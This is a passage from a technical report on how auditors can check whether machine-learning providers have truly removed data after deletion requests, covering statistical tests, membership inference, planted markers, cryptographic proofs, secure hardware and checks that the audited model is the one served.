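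SCRUB therefore matched the reference under the recovery test of Dehghani and colleagues but differed sharply from it here. Both findings can hold because a model may have lost most of its ability to recognise cars and still carry a trace of tampering in how it responds to them. The trace may not matter for knowledge removal, but it counts against a claim of record removal.

Comparing models' internal representations can also reveal traces, as it did in Khan and colleagues' audit. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) examined larger classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and found that every unlearned model was more similar to the original model than to the retrained one. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that auditors should therefore ask whether unlearning changed the model's internal representations as retraining would have.

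### Does recoverable knowledge mean failure?

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) takes the strict position, arguing that if a model regains facts after training on completely independent ones, this proves the facts were never removed. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, want evaluators to check the weights as well as behaviour for remaining knowledge, because attackers can exploit it. The strict position seems right for testing a claim that knowledge is gone, as long as the test includes the control. Without it, even a retrained model would fail, since any capable model can learn a fact with enough training.

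The alternative is to accept a model that resists recovery attempts made with realistic resources. Users of a hosted service can only send queries, and the provider can limit how many they send, watch for attacks and withdraw the model. If it takes a skilled team weeks to extract information about the woman's illness, most people who might misuse it will never get it. South Korea's rule on destroyed data, which refers to reasonable cost, fits this approach. The provider should then claim only that users can't recover the information within a stated budget.

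Even for a hosted service, tests that use only queries are not enough. A provider that sells fine-tuning lets customers train the model further. A provider may also train the model on retained data as routine maintenance or compress it to save money, and either change can bring knowledge back without an attacker. Before accepting the claim, an auditor should use the weights to test whether either change restores the knowledge, and should repeat the query tests after each update.

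Most of the case for accepting suppression no longer holds once the weights are public, because the provider can't limit attempts or recall other people's copies. If restoring the knowledge costs £5,000, one person can pay that and publish the restored model for everyone else to use free. The budget should therefore reflect what the most determined attacker would spend, with a margin for cheaper methods discovered later. An unlearning method that a dozen photographs can undo falls far short of that standard, so a developer planning to publish a model would do better to leave the sensitive data out of training.

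## What can an outside auditor learn by querying the model alone?

Without the weights, an auditor can still count how often a model reveals what it should have forgotten. If the photographed woman's name keeps appearing in the answers, the claim of knowledge removal fails. If it never appears, the auditor can put an upper limit on how often it would. The auditor will find it harder to tell whether the model behaves as if it had never been trained on her data, because that requires a comparison that often only the provider can supply.

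### How many questions are enough

Suppose an auditor asks 300 independent questions about the woman and no answer leaks anything. If the model leaked at a rate p, the chance of seeing no leaks would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099,

so the auditor can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation for this limit is 3 divided by the number of questions. Lowering it to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 questions.

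The limit holds only for the mix of questions the auditor drew from. If all 300 were typed in English and included her name, the result provides no evidence about portraits, other languages or hostile prompts. An attacker would use whichever kind works best, so each kind needs its own 300 questions.

Rewording a question also provides less evidence than asking a new one. Suppose the 300 questions are 30 questions in ten versions each, and answers to different versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. They are equivalent to about 300/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 55, independent questions, and the limit rises to about 5%.

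Comparing two models usually takes more work. To detect a difference between leak rates p₁ and p₂, the auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + z)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions per model. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and z depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. For 80% power z is 0.84, and for 90% it is 1.28.

| Leak rates to tell apart | Questions per model, 80% power | Questions per model, 90% power |
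|---|---|---|
| 10% and 3% | 190 | 260 |
| 6% and 3% | 750 | 1,000 |
| 4% and 3% | 5,300 | 7,100 |

Before accepting an unlearned model, the auditor should require evidence that its leak rate exceeds the reference model's by less than a stated margin. Finding no difference is not enough, because a small test will rarely detect one even if it exists. If both models have a true leak rate of 3%, showing this for a margin of 3 percentage points takes about 400 questions per model, at 95% confidence and 80% power. A margin of 1 point takes about 3,600 per model.

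### Why a correctly retrained model can fail

Counting leaks reduces every answer to a yes or a no. A two-sample test uses more of the output, and checks whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution. To compare an unlearned model with a retrained reference, the auditor would:

1. Collect outputs from both models.
2. Measure the distance between the two sets.
3. Pool the outputs, deal them at random into two new sets and measure the distance again, many times over.
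4. Reject the claim that the models match if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

A common choice of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a function that scores how similar any two outputs are:

MMD² = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) showed in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* why this is a poor test of unlearning. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and applied simple versions of four unlearning methods to make it forget ten randomly chosen images. They also retrained models without those images, using either half as many steps or a different batch size. The table shows how often each test rejected each kind of model, with their alternative, the three-sample test, in the last column.

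| Model | Two-sample, exact match | Two-sample, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained, half the steps | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained, different batch size | 100% | 40% | 0% |

The exact-match test rejected every model, including both retrained ones. The test in the middle column allows some tolerance, using a distance that is zero whenever two models satisfy (ε, δ)-unlearning with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. It still rejected the model retrained for half the steps every time, and it always passed the random-labels model. A two-sample test detects any difference between models, whether it comes from remembered images or a shorter training run.

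An auditor could avoid some of these false rejections by fixing the reference's training settings in advance. A fairer test would check whether the unlearned model matches at least one model that a reasonable training procedure could produce without the forget set. Ribero and colleagues consider this test but say nobody has a practical way to run it.

Asking more questions can't average out the randomness of training either. Suppose three reference models, retrained with different random choices, leak at 3%, 4% and 6%. An unlearned model that leaks at 6% is within their range, even though 750 questions would probably distinguish it from the first reference. The auditor needs several references to know how much variation is normal.

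### The three-sample test

The alternative asks a relative question: is the unlearned model closer to the retrained reference or to the original model? It works as follows:

1. The auditor collects outputs from the original, unlearned and retrained models.
2. The auditor estimates the MMD from the unlearned model to each of the other two.
3. The auditor subtracts the distance to the original from the distance to the reference, and works out the standard error of the result. Both distances use the same outputs from the unlearned model, so the calculation has to allow for the correlation between them.
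4. If the difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, the unlearned model is significantly closer to the original, and the claim fails at the 5% level.

Both retrained models passed every time, as they should. Random labels was the only unlearning method that passed, but this is not a reliable ranking of the methods. In *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, Google's account of the work, Ribero (2026) warns that the team used simplified versions of them.

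The test favors the provider because a model passes unless the auditor can show that it is closer to the original than to the reference. An auditor who collects too few outputs will therefore pass almost any model. A safer acceptance test would require significant evidence that the model is closer to the reference. Even then, a model that has moved 51% of the way from the original to the reference would pass with enough data.

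A badly damaged model can pass too. MMD behaves like straight-line distance. Suppose the original and reference models are 1 unit apart, and unlearning moves the model 10 units from the original, at right angles to the line between them. The unlearned model is then 10.05 units from the reference, and a test could easily miss the 0.05 difference. In Khan and colleagues' audit, training on random labels severely damaged the model at the highest learning rate, so an auditor should check accuracy on the retained data before trusting a pass.

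MMD can also miss what matters to the woman. Ribero gives the example of a model that behaves normally except when an exact prompt produces one highly specific output. The team developed other distances that can be better at finding such local differences, but their three-sample test uses only MMD. An auditor should therefore concentrate the queries on the forget set, where a local difference would appear.

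The test's main practical limitation is that it needs outputs from two models that an outsider doesn't have. The original model's outputs are easier to get, because an auditor who knows about the request in time can give the model a fixed set of prompts before unlearning and save the answers. After unlearning, only the provider has the original, and keeping it conflicts with the woman's request because it still contains her data. A regulator could allow the provider to keep a sealed copy until the audit ends.

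The retrained reference model has to come from the provider, or from someone with whom the provider shares the training data and code. If retraining costs too much, a version of the model saved before the provider added the forget set could serve as the reference instead. In every case, the auditor has to trust that the outputs come from the models the provider names.

### Two audits that disagree about fine-tuning

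Fine-tuning on the retain set is one of the simplest unlearning methods. The provider continues training without the forget set and hopes that the model gradually loses what it learned from that data. This method failed the three-sample test every time, a result Google publicised in June 2026. That same month, *Auditing Machine Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported that fine-tuning can unlearn effectively.

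| | Ribero and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the model closer to a retrained reference or to the original? | Does the model behave as if it were ignorant of the deleted data? |
| Comparison | Original and retrained models | No retrained baseline |
| Scope | Four methods, ten forgotten CIFAR-10 images | Ten methods, six datasets |
| Fine-tuning | Ineffective | Effective |

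The different questions probably explain much of the disagreement. A fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights and may keep much of its behavior, so it can remain closer to the original even if its outputs no longer show any trace of the forgotten images. Repeating the three-sample test on ten images that none of the models trained on would be a useful control. If the fine-tuned model is still closer to the original, their shared training explains the earlier result at least as well as retained information about the forgotten images does.

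The ignorance test may also measure something other than record removal. Ye and colleagues found that retraining and fine-tuning can succeed "even when the target data remain in the original dataset". If the further training also included those records, it can't have removed their influence in the formal sense, even if the model seems ignorant of them.

A third audit, in which Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested claimed values of ε, supports the stricter verdict. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, fine-tuning for 50 passes through the data still left a strong trace of the forget set. The lower bound on ε was 84 even when the forget set came from largely different classes than the retain set. In that setting, some unlearned models classified less than 3% of the forget set correctly, yet the auditor could still detect what they had been trained on.

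When a provider claims to have removed a record, the evidence therefore favours treating fine-tuning as inadequate unless the provider can show otherwise. When the claim is that knowledge was removed, a model that no longer produces the information is closer to what the woman wants, provided recovery tests don't bring it back.

The audits' results agree more closely for other methods. Ye and colleagues found that methods based on the curvature of the error surface failed even when they came with a formal certificate, and one such method also left the largest trace in the tests by Sarmasarkar and colleagues. Ye and colleagues used datasets that include news articles, pictures of house numbers and images of skin cancer. They report that the audit also works on large language models, but they don't report trying it on models that combine images and text.

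### Testing a single photograph

Membership inference doesn't require the original model, but its results are easy to misread. Many studies score it by its AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random record from the forget set above a random record the model was not trained on. An AUC of 0.5 means the test can't separate the two groups, and many evaluators take that as a sign of forgetting.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tried this test on models that had certainly forgotten the deleted texts. They fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. The retrained models scored about 0.47, close to chance, on abstracts of scientific papers, but 0.12 and 0.26 on passages from books. A rule requiring a score near 0.5 would therefore have rejected a perfect deletion.

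This probably happened because the comparison passages came from a different set of books. When Gulati and Wunder replaced them with unused passages from the same source as the forget set, the 0.26 rose to 0.52. They made this change after seeing the problem and on only one of the two models. Still, the result suggests that the photographed woman's case would be tested more fairly with unused pictures from the same photo session as those in the training data. Pictures taken last week may differ from the training pictures in her age, her hair and the camera.

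A score near chance can also come from a broken model. Gulati and Wunder tried seven strengths of a method that alternates gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set. At four strengths, the average score was near chance, but the model had become at least 12 times worse, as measured by perplexity, at predicting the texts it should have kept.

Calibrated tests avoid some of these problems by judging each record against its own history. In U-LiRA, a well-known version for unlearning, the auditor trains many similar models, called shadow models. Some train on the record and then unlearn it, and others never see it. The auditor notes each model's confidence p in the right answer, converts it to a score

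s = ln(p/(1 − p)),

and fits a bell curve to each group's scores. The audited model's score then gives a likelihood ratio:

Λ = (height of the "trained, then unlearned" curve at s) / (height of the "never seen" curve at s).

Suppose the audited model is 89% confident about one of the woman's photographs, so s = 2.1. Shadow models that unlearned the photograph average 2.0 and those that never trained on it average 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. Λ is then e^2.4, or about 11, so the score is about 11 times as likely if the model once trained on the photograph than if it never did. If both groups averaged 2.0, Λ would be 1 and the score would not be evidence either way.

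Besides query access, an auditor testing whether a model has forgotten a record needs the model's answer probabilities, data similar to its training data, and enough knowledge of the training and unlearning methods to train many imitations of it, called shadow models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, point out that the strongest tests of this kind can take more computation than retraining the model. Their alternative, IAM, needs only one shadow model and scores how completely the model has forgotten each record. Using IAM, they found that some recent approximate unlearning methods made models forget too little and others too much.

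Calibrated tests have generally found more remaining influence of the deleted data than simpler tests did. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced RULI, which measures how well a method unlearned each record and how much privacy risk remains for that record. RULI's attacks succeeded more often than earlier ones and exposed risks that average scores had understated.

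For language models, *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* strengthened the U-LiRA test into U-LiRA+, which detected unlearned texts with very high confidence. The paper also showed that unlearning can expose a text further, because an attacker can infer what the provider removed by comparing the model before and after.

Sun, Wei and Zou (2026) argue in *SMI* that ordinary membership inference inevitably overstates how well unlearning has worked. They prove, under their assumptions, that a model's internal representations of unlearned records differ in position from those of records it never saw. A record can therefore stop looking like training data without looking like new data. U-LiRA should suffer less from this problem because its shadow models include some that have been through unlearning. SMI instead estimates what share of the unlearned records look like unseen ones,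 without training shadow models. However, the auditor needs access to the model's internal representations as well as its answers.

### Tests without a retrained reference

The subset independence test, described in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), requires only the forget set and the model's outputs, with no retraining or extra classifier. It is based on the idea that training on a group of records leaves statistical dependence among the model's outputs for them. The test measures this dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, a standard measure of whether quantities vary together. If the outputs for the forget set still show the dependence typical of training data, the model has probably not forgotten that set.

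In the paper's experiments, the test reliably separated groups of records that the model had trained on from groups it had not, but it assumes that the forget set is a small random part of the training data. Forty photographs of one woman don't meet this assumption because they resemble each other. A model that was never trained on them may also give related outputs, and the test could wrongly fail it. An auditor could check for this by running the test on forty photographs of a similar person who was never in the data.

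An auditor can also compare the same model's outputs before and after unlearning. *TAPE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the new outputs from the old ones and trains a second model to reconstruct the deleted pictures from the difference. A closer reconstruction is supposed to mean that unlearning removed more information. To train the second model, the auditor has to estimate how deleting each picture would change the original model, which requires that model's weights as well as its saved outputs. Anyone else with the same access might also be able to reconstruct the pictures.

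A model's outputs can change even when nothing has been deleted. Gulati and Wunder gave their models a routine update with 200 new texts and deleted nothing, yet the average error on the forget set still moved by 6% to 13% of the change that exact retraining would have caused. The auditor should therefore check that the outputs changed more for the deleted records than for records the provider kept.

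This comparison worked very well when retraining had really removed the records, with AUCs above 0.99. But it would produce many false alarms if someone used it to search for deleted records. Suppose a test flags 98% of deleted records and 1% of the others, and there are 100 other records for each deleted one. About half of the flagged records, 0.98/(0.98 + 1), would be deleted ones. Gulati and Wunder estimate that between 37% and 79% of the records flagged by their two best tests would be deleted ones at that ratio.

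A provider can also manufacture the difference. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want providers to offer users evidence of deletion, in the form of a gap

G = average over the answer's tokens of [log p(original model) − log p(unlearned model)],

where a token is a word or part of a word. The gap should be large for deleted data and near zero for the rest. Some methods, including plain gradient ascent, leave too small a gap, so the researchers train the unlearned model until the gap on the forget set reaches 6. The unlearned model then finds each token of the old answer about 400 times less likely, on average.

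They then use this gap to filter the public service's output. The original model drafts each answer, and the system rejects the draft and tries again if the gap is too large. On two text benchmarks, the complete system matched a retrained model both on the strength of this evidence and on how little its answers revealed about the deleted data. But the original model still writes the drafts and retains everything it learned. By the definitions used here, this is output suppression, which an auditor limited to queries could easily mistake for removal.

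### Markers planted in the data

An auditor can make forgetting easier to detect by planting something distinctive in the data. In Athena, a scheme from 2022, users add a small pattern to some of their pictures before training and give those pictures a chosen wrong label. The model learns to give that label to any picture with the pattern. After the users ask for deletion, the pattern should no longer trigger that label.

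Because the signal is so strong, a few queries are enough. Suppose the pattern works 90% of the time if the provider has kept the data and 10% of the time, by chance, if it has deleted the data. The auditor tries ten pictures and fails the provider if the pattern works on five or more. If the trials are independent, a provider that deleted the data would fail about 0.16% of the time, and one that kept it would pass about 0.015% of the time.

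However, people rarely know before training that they will later want their data removed. The marker may also disappear before the information that matters. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues found that the marker had stopped working completely while accuracy on the genuine deleted pictures was still around 80%. Accuracy on new pictures was also around 80%, so the model may have been recognising digits in general rather than remembering the deleted pictures. Still, the result shows that a marker's disappearance does not prove that anything else has been removed.

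*EVE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts the marker in the deletion request instead of planting it before training. The user picks a few test pictures that the model was not trained on but classifies correctly. The user then makes small changes to the pictures in the request, calculated so that unlearning them will also make the model misclassify the test pictures. If the model's answers on the test pictures change afterwards, the provider has probably processed the request. In experiments on four datasets, EVE was about as effective as markers planted before training and much faster.

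To calculate the changes, the user must know which unlearning method the provider will use and how the model's errors vary with its weights. A user without the model can try to build an imitation of it from its answers. EVE also depends on the provider unlearning the altered pictures it receives. If the provider instead deletes its own stored copies and retrains from scratch, it never uses the altered pictures. The test pictures would then keep their correct labels, and EVE could wrongly report a perfect deletion as a failure. Providers may also object to a test that makes their model mislabel other pictures.

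The next table lists what each test needs in addition to queries to the unlearned model.

| Test | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Counting leaks | Facts about the forget set to ask about |
| Three-sample test | Outputs from the original model and a retrained reference |
| U-LiRA, U-LiRA+ and RULI | Answer probabilities, similar data and many shadow models |
| IAM | The records and one shadow model |
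| Subset independence | The forget set |
| TAPE | The forget set, outputs saved before unlearning and the original model's weights |
| Athena | Marked records in the original training data |
| EVE | A marked deletion request, an agreed unlearning method, and the model or an imitation of it |

A search found no trial of these tests, apart from counting leaks, on a vision-language model or an image generator. Adapting them would take some work, because a classifier gives one confidence figure per picture while a vision-language model writes an answer many words long. Markers might be the easiest to adapt. A photographer could put an invented detail, such as a false middle name, in the captions of her pictures and later ask the model for it both by picture and by name. Nobody could guess the detail, so even a few correct answers would be strong evidence that the model still had the captions.

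### What the auditor learns about everyone else

Queries that reveal whether a provider has deleted one person's data can also reveal whose data it kept. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, prove this for convex models, whose error surface has a single lowest point. They consider a provider that makes only a fraction η of the required weight change, and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the retained data.

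In these models, unlearning shifts the weights by an amount proportional to H⁻¹G/n, where G is the sum of the deleted records' gradients, H is the curvature of the training error and n is the number of training records. A dishonest provider leaves a share 1 − η of this shift undone. A single retained record, such as a colleague's photograph, shifts the weights by about H⁻¹g/n, where g is its gradient. The auditor sees both shifts only through their effect on the model's answers. If g and G point in similar directions, a query that is sensitive to the unfinished deletion is also sensitive to the colleague's photograph.

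The strength of this link is

κ = |ρ|/(1 − η) × (size of g)/(size of G),

where ρ measures how well the two directions line up, from −1 to 1. The theorem then states that

β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′) − error terms.

Here α is the false acceptance rate, α′ is the false rejection rate, and β is the auditor's advantage in guessing whether the colleague's photograph was in the training data. The error terms are small when the dataset is much larger than the number of queries. An audit with low error rates must therefore leak some information about any record whose κ is not close to zero.

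In simulations with requests covering up to a tenth of the data, κ was at least 0.2 for the most exposed record. Ignoring the error terms, a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 10% make β at least 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17. At β = 0.17, an auditor who starts with even odds would guess correctly 58.5% of the time instead of 50%. An audit that can catch a nearly honest provider exposes more, because it has to detect a smaller discrepancy.

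Leakage varies across retained records. Most had little in common with the deleted ones, so κ was near zero for them and the theorem guarantees almost no leakage. κ also tended to shrink as the forget set grew. The people most at risk are those whose data resembles the deleted data, such as colleagues photographed for the same staff directory.

The proof does not cover neural networks, but Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in two experiments, one with shopping records and one with CIFAR-10 images. As the number of queries rose to 30, the auditor got better at both detecting incomplete unlearning and guessing which records were in the retain set. Ten random queries were enough to detect that a provider had done only a tenth of the unlearning. Removing images from a single class exposed the remaining members of that class more than removing random images did.

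Adding noise to the answers doesn't remove the conflict, because the noise hides both signals and the auditor can compensate by asking more questions. Limiting the auditor to harmless queries doesn't remove it either, because a list of queries designed to avoid the retained records would reveal which records those are. Tang and colleagues suggest combining differential privacy with cryptographic proof that the provider ran the unlearning procedure, but they consider a fully private and reliable audit an open problem.

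This drawback seems acceptable when the auditor is a regulator or is bound by confidentiality, because the theorem concerns what the auditor could infer, not what the public learns from a verdict. It is a stronger objection to letting anyone run such tests or publishing all the answers. The auditor should ask only as many questions as the permitted error rates require, and delete the answers once the time for an appeal has passed.

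## What evidence would hold up if the provider misreports?

A model can pass black-box tests, which check only its outputs, without having changed internally. These tests therefore work best when the provider is careless or mistaken rather than dishonest. A provider may have reasons to mislead, because unlearning costs money and can make a model less accurate.

Full access to the training data, code and logs would help an auditor, but those contain trade secrets and other people's records. Researchers have proposed several kinds of evidence that expose less.

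### Comparing activations before and after

In November 2026, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, proposed a grey-box test. The auditor runs the original and unlearned models on the same pictures and records their activations, without seeing the weights or the training logs. The test works as follows:

1. The auditor collects the forget set and an equal number of retained pictures. If the request concerns individual records, the retained pictures come from the same classes.
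2. For each picture, the auditor measures four changes between the models: which units are most active, the direction of the activations as a whole, which ten reference pictures have the most similar activations, and how closely the picture still resembles others with its label.
3. For each measurement, the auditor subtracts the average change in the retained pictures from the average change in the forgotten ones.
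4. The auditor shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" 1,000 times to see how large these differences get by chance, and rescales the real differences accordingly.
5. The claim passes if the second largest of the four results exceeds 95% of its shuffled counterparts.

Using the second-largest result requires at least two measurements to agree. The retained pictures matter because any further training shifts a model's activations a little. When Zhou and colleagues left them out, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for requests to remove a whole class, and from 95.7% to 77.4% for requests to remove individual records.

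The provider has to produce evidence of change to pass. This is safer than Google's three-sample test, in which a model passes unless the auditor can show a problem.

Zhou and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs labelled by person. The test's average accuracy was 98.9% for class requests, which remove a whole category or every picture of one person, and 94.9% for sample requests, which remove a tenth of the training pictures. The test also rejected more than 99% of the models whose internal representations had not changed. All the models were image classifiers, so it is not yet known how well the test works on vision-language models or image generators.

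"Accuracy" here is the share of models that passed after an unlearning method had actually run, so it implies a false rejection rate of about 1% for class requests and 5% for sample requests. It doesn't give the false acceptance rate for models that have forgotten too little, because most of the methods were approximate and the figure doesn't show how much each one removed.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues retrained models on data that excluded only part of the forget set, then tested them on the entire forget set.

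| Share of the request carried out | Passed, class request | Passed, sample request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| All | 99.6% | 96.1% |

The test is very good at detecting a provider that did almost nothing, but it would usually pass one that left out a quarter of the data. It also measures movement away from the original model, not towards a retrained one. Since most of the models in Khan and colleagues' audit moved away from the reference internally, a pass can't establish that the records were removed.

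The random error also depends on how many pictures the request covers. The CIFAR-10 sample requests covered 5,000 pictures. With 40 pictures, the error would be about 11 times larger if the pictures were independent. The photographed woman's case is more like the FaceScrub class requests, which removed one person completely. The test passed 98% to 99% of the genuine removals for those requests.

The test exposes little of the provider's technology but requires some of the provider's data. For sample requests, the reference pictures, of which there can be up to 10,000, also come from the retain set. An auditor who receives other people's photographs needs a legal basis for handling them.

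### Proving that the procedure ran

A cryptographic proof gives evidence about the unlearning procedure, which Thudi and colleagues consider the only thing an auditor can verify. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, which Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues presented at the SaTML security conference in 2025, describes such a system. The system relies on hashes, short fingerprints of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and finding two inputs with the same hash is practically impossible.

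1. The provider and its users agree on a training procedure and an unlearning procedure, including the settings and the source of randomness.
2. The provider publishes hashes of the model, the information that the procedures store between updates, a list of training records and a list of deleted records. This commits the provider to all four without revealing them.
3. After each update, the provider publishes new hashes and a proof that the agreed procedure turned the old version into the new one. The proof also shows that no record is on both lists and that nothing has disappeared from the deleted list.
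4. The woman receives a separate proof that her record is on the deleted list. Because the lists can't overlap, her record is not on the training list.

The proofs are SNARKs, which let someone check a calculation without seeing its private inputs. The provider has to prove that it carried out the original training correctly, as well as the deletion, because otherwise the starting model might have come from different data. Someone also has to check every later update, or the provider could add the deleted record back. Users can leave that work to an auditor.

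The main obstacle is the computing time the proofs require. Eisenhofer and colleagues timed them on a server, using 100 records with ten features each and three passes through the data.

| Model | Time to prove training | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Logistic regression | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Neural network, 2 hidden neurons | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
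| Neural network, 4 hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The largest of these networks has about 50 weights, while a vision-language model has billions. Proving time also grew in proportion to the amount of data. Proving that ten records had been deleted from the linear model took almost five minutes with retraining and 53 seconds with gradient ascent.

These timings could be improved. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a proof of training designed for large language models. Eisenhofer and colleagues expect that proofs of training could be extended to cover unlearning by retraining.

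Even a proof that took little compute to produce would show only that the provider followed the agreed procedure, not that the procedure works. A provider could prove that it ran gradient ascent correctly, yet a little further training might still bring the knowledge back. The parties therefore have to test the procedure before they agree on it.

The proof also covers only the exact record. A cropped copy of the woman's photograph has a different hash, so it could stay on the training list. Someone has to search for copies and add them to the request before the provider makes its commitment.

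A provider could also forge unlearning by picking training batches that reproduce the influence of the deleted data. *ZK-APEX* (2025) warns that a proof of retraining can look valid even then. Fixing the random choices before training, as Eisenhofer and colleagues' design allows, would give the provider fewer ways to forge. The proof system in *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is designed specifically to resist forging. It also covers requests to remove a class or a single feature, such as everyone's age, by marking each item as included in the calculation or left out.

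*ZK-APEX* proves an approximate update, which avoids retraining. It is meant for cases where users have adapted personal copies of a model to their own data and the provider wants every copy to forget a certain class.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read or alter. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the program it loaded, and the signature can be traced back to the manufacturer. If the hash matches the agreed unlearning program, the auditor knows which program ran without seeing the data.

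Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that secure hardware could replace the SNARKs in their system. This would avoid the computation needed to create the proofs, but the auditor would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Attackers can also sometimes infer secrets from side channels, such as how long a calculation takes.

Most of today's secure environments run on ordinary processors, which are too slow to train large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) splits differentially private training between a secure environment and an unprotected graphics processor (GPU). The secure environment holds the model and makes the random choices, while the GPU does the heavy calculations. The secure environment then repeats some of those calculations to check the GPU's results.

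Spot checks like these detect widespread errors well but often miss rare ones, and one person's photographs may affect only a few steps. Suppose 10 of 100,000 training steps are false. Repeating 1,000 random steps would reveal at least one of them only about 10% of the time. For a 95% chance, the secure part would have to repeat about 26,000. The alternative is to run everything on secure hardware.

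Newer GPUs make that alternative more realistic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a mode that encrypts the connections between chips and protects the model's weights while they are in use. An outsider can verify both the GPU and the software environment before trusting the machine.

The GPU's own report confirms that the GPU is genuine and identifies its firmware and driver, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). To learn which model is running, the auditor would also need the attested software to hash the weights it loads and include that hash in a signed statement.

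### Forgetting built in before training

A developer can also prepare a model for deletion requests in advance. *TrustErase*, by Hendrix, Russo and colleagues (2026), in a paper of the same name, uses LoRA, in which the added weights normally form a product of two matrices, B and A. TrustErase puts a secret matrix between them:

change to the model's weights = B × Cₖ × A.

Each C, called a passport, corresponds to one thing the model may later have to forget. The developer trains A and B so that the model forgets class 1 when it uses passport C₁, class 2 when it uses C₂, and so on. When an unlearning request arrives, the developer releases the version with the matching passport, without further training.

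Before release, the developer splits the passport in two and merges the halves into A and B to hide it from outsiders. An authority with the original A and B can reconstruct the passport from the released weights and compare it with the registered one.

On CIFAR-10, the model classified no images from the forgotten class correctly and 96.8% of the other images correctly, compared with 96.5% for a retrained model. Preparing it for eleven configurations took about an hour, while other methods needed 19 minutes on average to forget one class.

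However, the developer has to choose what the model might forget before training it. The woman could use the scheme only if the developer had already given her a passport. Hendrix and colleagues have tested the scheme with up to 100 targets, and it can't give each photograph its own passport. The audit also depends on an honest authority, although Hendrix and colleagues suggest that a cryptographic proof could eventually replace that authority.

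The developer trains all the configurations together, using the data that the model may later forget. The audit confirms that the released version has the right passport, but the provider still has everything it needs to switch back, so the method is closer to suppressing records than to removing them.

The next table compares the four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | When to arrange it | What a pass shows | What the auditor has to trust |
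|---|---|---|---|
| Activation comparison | Before unlearning, to keep the original model | The model changed more on the forgotten data than on retained data | The system that reports the activations |
| Cryptographic proof | Before training | The agreed procedures ran on the committed data | The cryptography |
| Secure hardware | Before the step that needs checking | The attested program ran | The manufacturer |
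| TrustErase | Before training | The release contains the registered passport | The authority that holds the original matrices |

For a model that a company has already trained, the activation comparison and secure hardware are the most realistic options. Secure hardware could show that an unlearning program ran on the model, but not what data the model had been trained on.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

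A provider could pass an audit with one model and serve another. This might happen by accident, for example if an engineer restores an older version after a fault. Zhou and colleagues leave this problem outside the scope of their test, and Eisenhofer and colleagues treat it as separate from proving unlearning.

The auditor can record a hash of the audited weights. The provider then has to show that its public service uses weights with the same hash. It could use verifiable inference, which attaches a cryptographic proof to each answer, or run the service on secure hardware that hashes the weights when it loads them. Secure hardware seems more practical for large models, but every machine that answers users would need an attestation.

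A hash of a model's weights changes if even one weight does, so every update breaks the link to the audit. This is inconvenient, but it also means that if a provider audits the full-precision model and serves a compressed one, the hashes won't match and the auditor will know that the compressed version needs its own test. A separate test matters because storing weights at lower precision brought back much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge in some text models.

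To check a claim of output suppression, the auditor has to record the versions of the filters and the system prompt as well as the weights. A retrieval index may change every day, so repeatedly testing the live service would be more practical than approving one version of the index.

If none of this is available, the auditor can save the audited model's answers to a set of prompts and compare them with the public service's answers. A clear difference is a reason to investigate, but a match is weaker evidence because the original and unlearned models may agree on almost everything except the forget set.

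### How often to inspect, and how much to fine

The provider's behaviour also depends on how likely it is to get caught and what happens if it does. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a provider and an auditor.

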